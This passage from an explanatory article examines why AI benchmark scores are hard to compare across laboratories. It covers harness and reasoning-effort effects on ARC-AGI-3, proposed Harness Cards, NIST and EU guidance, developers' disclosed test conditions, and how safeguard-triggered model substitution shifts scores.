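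Evaluators can save money by testing only some of the combinations. With three models, three harnesses and three effort levels, a Latin square design needs nine combinations instead of 27 and still tests every model once in each harness and once at each effort level. But it separates the effects of model, harness and effort level correctly only if these factors do not interact, and finding interactions is the main reason for running a grid.

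ARC Prize ran a small grid on Astra, with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The 12 results cost about $358,500 in total. In these results, reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by about 3 points with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning effort set to none in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

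Some of this pattern may come from the scale, because a score of 98% has hardly any room to rise. Oddly, Astra did twice as well with no effort as with low effort in the Standard harness. That gap of almost 18 points seems large for chance, but ARC Prize gives only one score per combination and no margin of error. The grid covers only one model, so it cannot show whether the Provider Adapter's features help OpenAI's models more than other companies' models.

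### Publishing the conditions

Disclosing test conditions requires no extra runs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a *Harness Card*, a seven-part form that evaluators would publish with every agent score. The table shows some of the card's entries for the most elaborate of the researchers' three harnesses.

| Part | Examples of what to disclose | Their "Full" harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Type of machine, network access, time and step limits | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
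| Tools | List of tools, how the harness reports errors | Only tools relevant to the task, structured error messages |
| Context | Size limit, how the harness shortens old material | 32,000 tokens, summaries of older steps |
| Scheduling | Retries, stopping rule, delegation to other agents | Three attempts, can go back three checkpoints |
| Observability | Which records the evaluator keeps | Full records, ten saved checkpoints |
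| Verification | Checks on the model's output | Self-checks, validation, detection of loops |
| Governance | Permissions, points where a person must approve | A list of permitted tools |

A Harness Card describes the software that ran the model, while an Eval Factsheet describes the test. The factsheet's questions fall under five headings, including what the test measures and how reliable and valid it is. Someone comparing two agent scores would want both documents.

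Even then, some gaps would remain, because the minimum list for a Harness Card does not mention memory limits, reasoning effort or the company serving the model, all of which can change a score. Evaluators may add these details, but they have to know that the details matter. SPEC had the same problem with link order.

With disclosure, readers of the two invented papers could have seen that conditions X and Y differed, but not whether the difference changed the scores by 1 point or 10. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also concede that disclosure may not stop a developer from picking a harness because it makes one model look better.

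Some developers already publish most of what a card would contain. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a web page about the benchmark, summarises the conditions behind an 82% score for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, including the Terminus-2 harness, five attempts at each of 89 tasks, maximum effort, a budget of 1 million tokens per task and the standard time limits. Each container was guaranteed the recommended resources and could use up to three times as much. According to the page, OpenAI used a specialised harness for GPT-5.4's 75.1%, so the 7-point gap between the models is inexact. With this much detail, another laboratory could test GPT-5.4 under nearly the same conditions.

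### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance does not require companies to use the same test conditions. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks is voluntary. It sets out good practice for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, so it is closest to the disclosure approach.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, those the EU considers a systemic risk. Companies that sign this chapter commit to drawing out a model's full abilities, for instance by adapting the harness, the tools and the amount of computation. At a minimum, their tests should draw out as much ability as a likely misuser could and match how customers will use the model.

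The EU code therefore favours running each system at its best, which makes sense for a regulator who wants to know how dangerous one model could be. But two companies could follow the code closely and still produce scores that nobody can compare.

### What developers disclosed in late 2026

In its September release note for Astra, OpenAI compared up to six models on dozens of tests and explained many of the conditions in footnotes. Its approach varied from test to test.

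| Test | Conditions that OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Astra received an extra instruction, similar to one in Codex, asking for clean code that fits the project |
| ExploitGym (hacking) | OpenAI lifted the six-hour limit for its own models, and used Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards, for the Fable scores |
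| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, and Claude Opus 5 answered when Fable 5.1 refused |
| Computer-use safety | All models ran in one generic harness |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No harness named |

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 57.9% to 55.8%. OpenAI probably copied the 55.8% from Anthropic, which reports the same figure, so the two scores may come from different laboratories' setups. The older Claude Fable 5 gives some idea of how much that could matter. OpenAI lists it at 44.5%, but Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026) reports 42.0% from Anthropic's testing. That 2.5-point difference is larger than Astra's 2.1-point lead.

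OpenAI also seems to have combined sources on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work. It reported the public leaderboard's scores for Claude Opus 5 (30.0%) and Fable 5 (21.4%). According to Tabbit, Anthropic measured 29.0% and 24.7% in its own setup and attributed the differences to noise. For Fable 5.1, OpenAI used Anthropic's figure of 52.6%. Astra scored 64.6%, so a mismatch of 3 points would not change the models' order.

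These differences do not always favour the company that publishes the scores. Vellum, which reproduced Anthropic's September figures, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6% on AutomationBench, a test of office work, while OpenAI's own figure is 18.1%.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November with a similar table. Franzen reports that Fable scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, against 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but that Fable ran at extra-high effort and Carbon at medium. Carbon might have scored higher with more effort, but Fable's own score fell at maximum effort, and Kapoor and colleagues found that more effort lowered accuracy in most of their runs. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, the laboratories used different tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges in the technical report on the models.

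Safeguards cause another problem, because they can change which model answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When these protections stopped Claude Fable 5 during a task in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 took over, and evaluators had to search the logs to detect the switch. Most evaluators used Anthropic's API, which returned a refusal instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators chose a "pure" test of Fable alone and others a "practical" test that included refusals and substitute models.

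The choice can change a score by several points. Vals AI, an independent tester, reports in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that the model scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two Opus models as substitutes, and 79.03% when every attempt that used a substitute counts as a failure. Substitutes helped with 23 of the 267 attempts. The drop of 5.99 points equals 16 attempts, so 16 of the 23 had succeeded. The higher score is more useful to customers who will have the same substitutes, and the lower one to readers who want to know what Fable 5.1 did alone.

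### Reading two ARC-AGI-3 scores

OpenAI's release note lists Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same row as 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many news outlets, including TNW, repeated the comparison with Sol. TNW later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. The scores for Astra and Opus 5 also came from different harnesses. The Opus 5 score had already appeared in *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, which also gives the effort level and the cost.

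| Condition | Astra, 99.9% | Claude Opus 5, 30.2% | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | ARC-AGI-3 | ARC-AGI-3 | Yes |
| Games | Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize does not publish | Probably the same set | Probably |
| Reasoning effort | High | High | Same label, perhaps different amounts of reasoning |
| Cost | $18,817 | About $20,700 | Nearly |
| Harness | Provider Adapter | Standard | No |
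| Choice of result | Best of six effort levels | Unknown | Unknown |
| Number of repeat runs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The harness is the most serious mismatch, but ARC Prize also tested Astra in the Standard harness, which supplies one of the two missing results.

| Model at high effort | Standard harness | Harness with its developer's features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.8% | 99.9% |
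| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | No official score |

The gap of 69.7 points in OpenAI's table is the sum of two parts:

99.9 − 30.2 = (99.9 − 54.8) + (54.8 − 30.2) = 45.1 + 24.6

So 45.1 points, nearly two-thirds of the gap, come from moving Astra to a different harness. The other 24.6 points are Astra's lead when both models use the Standard harness.

Someone choosing a model to build on with a simple harness of this kind can conclude that Astra is clearly better at these games. The usual variation between runs is unlikely to explain a lead of 24.6 points, although the exact size of the lead is uncertain because the number of repeats is unknown.

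Customers cannot tell from these scores how far apart the two companies' complete products are. The 99.9% score fairly describes Astra with OpenAI's features, but there is no matching score for Opus 5 with Anthropic's.

The 30.2% also understates what Opus 5 can do. Its reported score is 99.95% in the harness of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents. The toolkit's developers reported that result themselves, and it probably covers the public games, so it is not directly comparable with Astra's 99.9%. It is still good evidence that the Standard harness lowers Opus 5's score too, and that enough engineering could almost close the gap between the two models on this benchmark.
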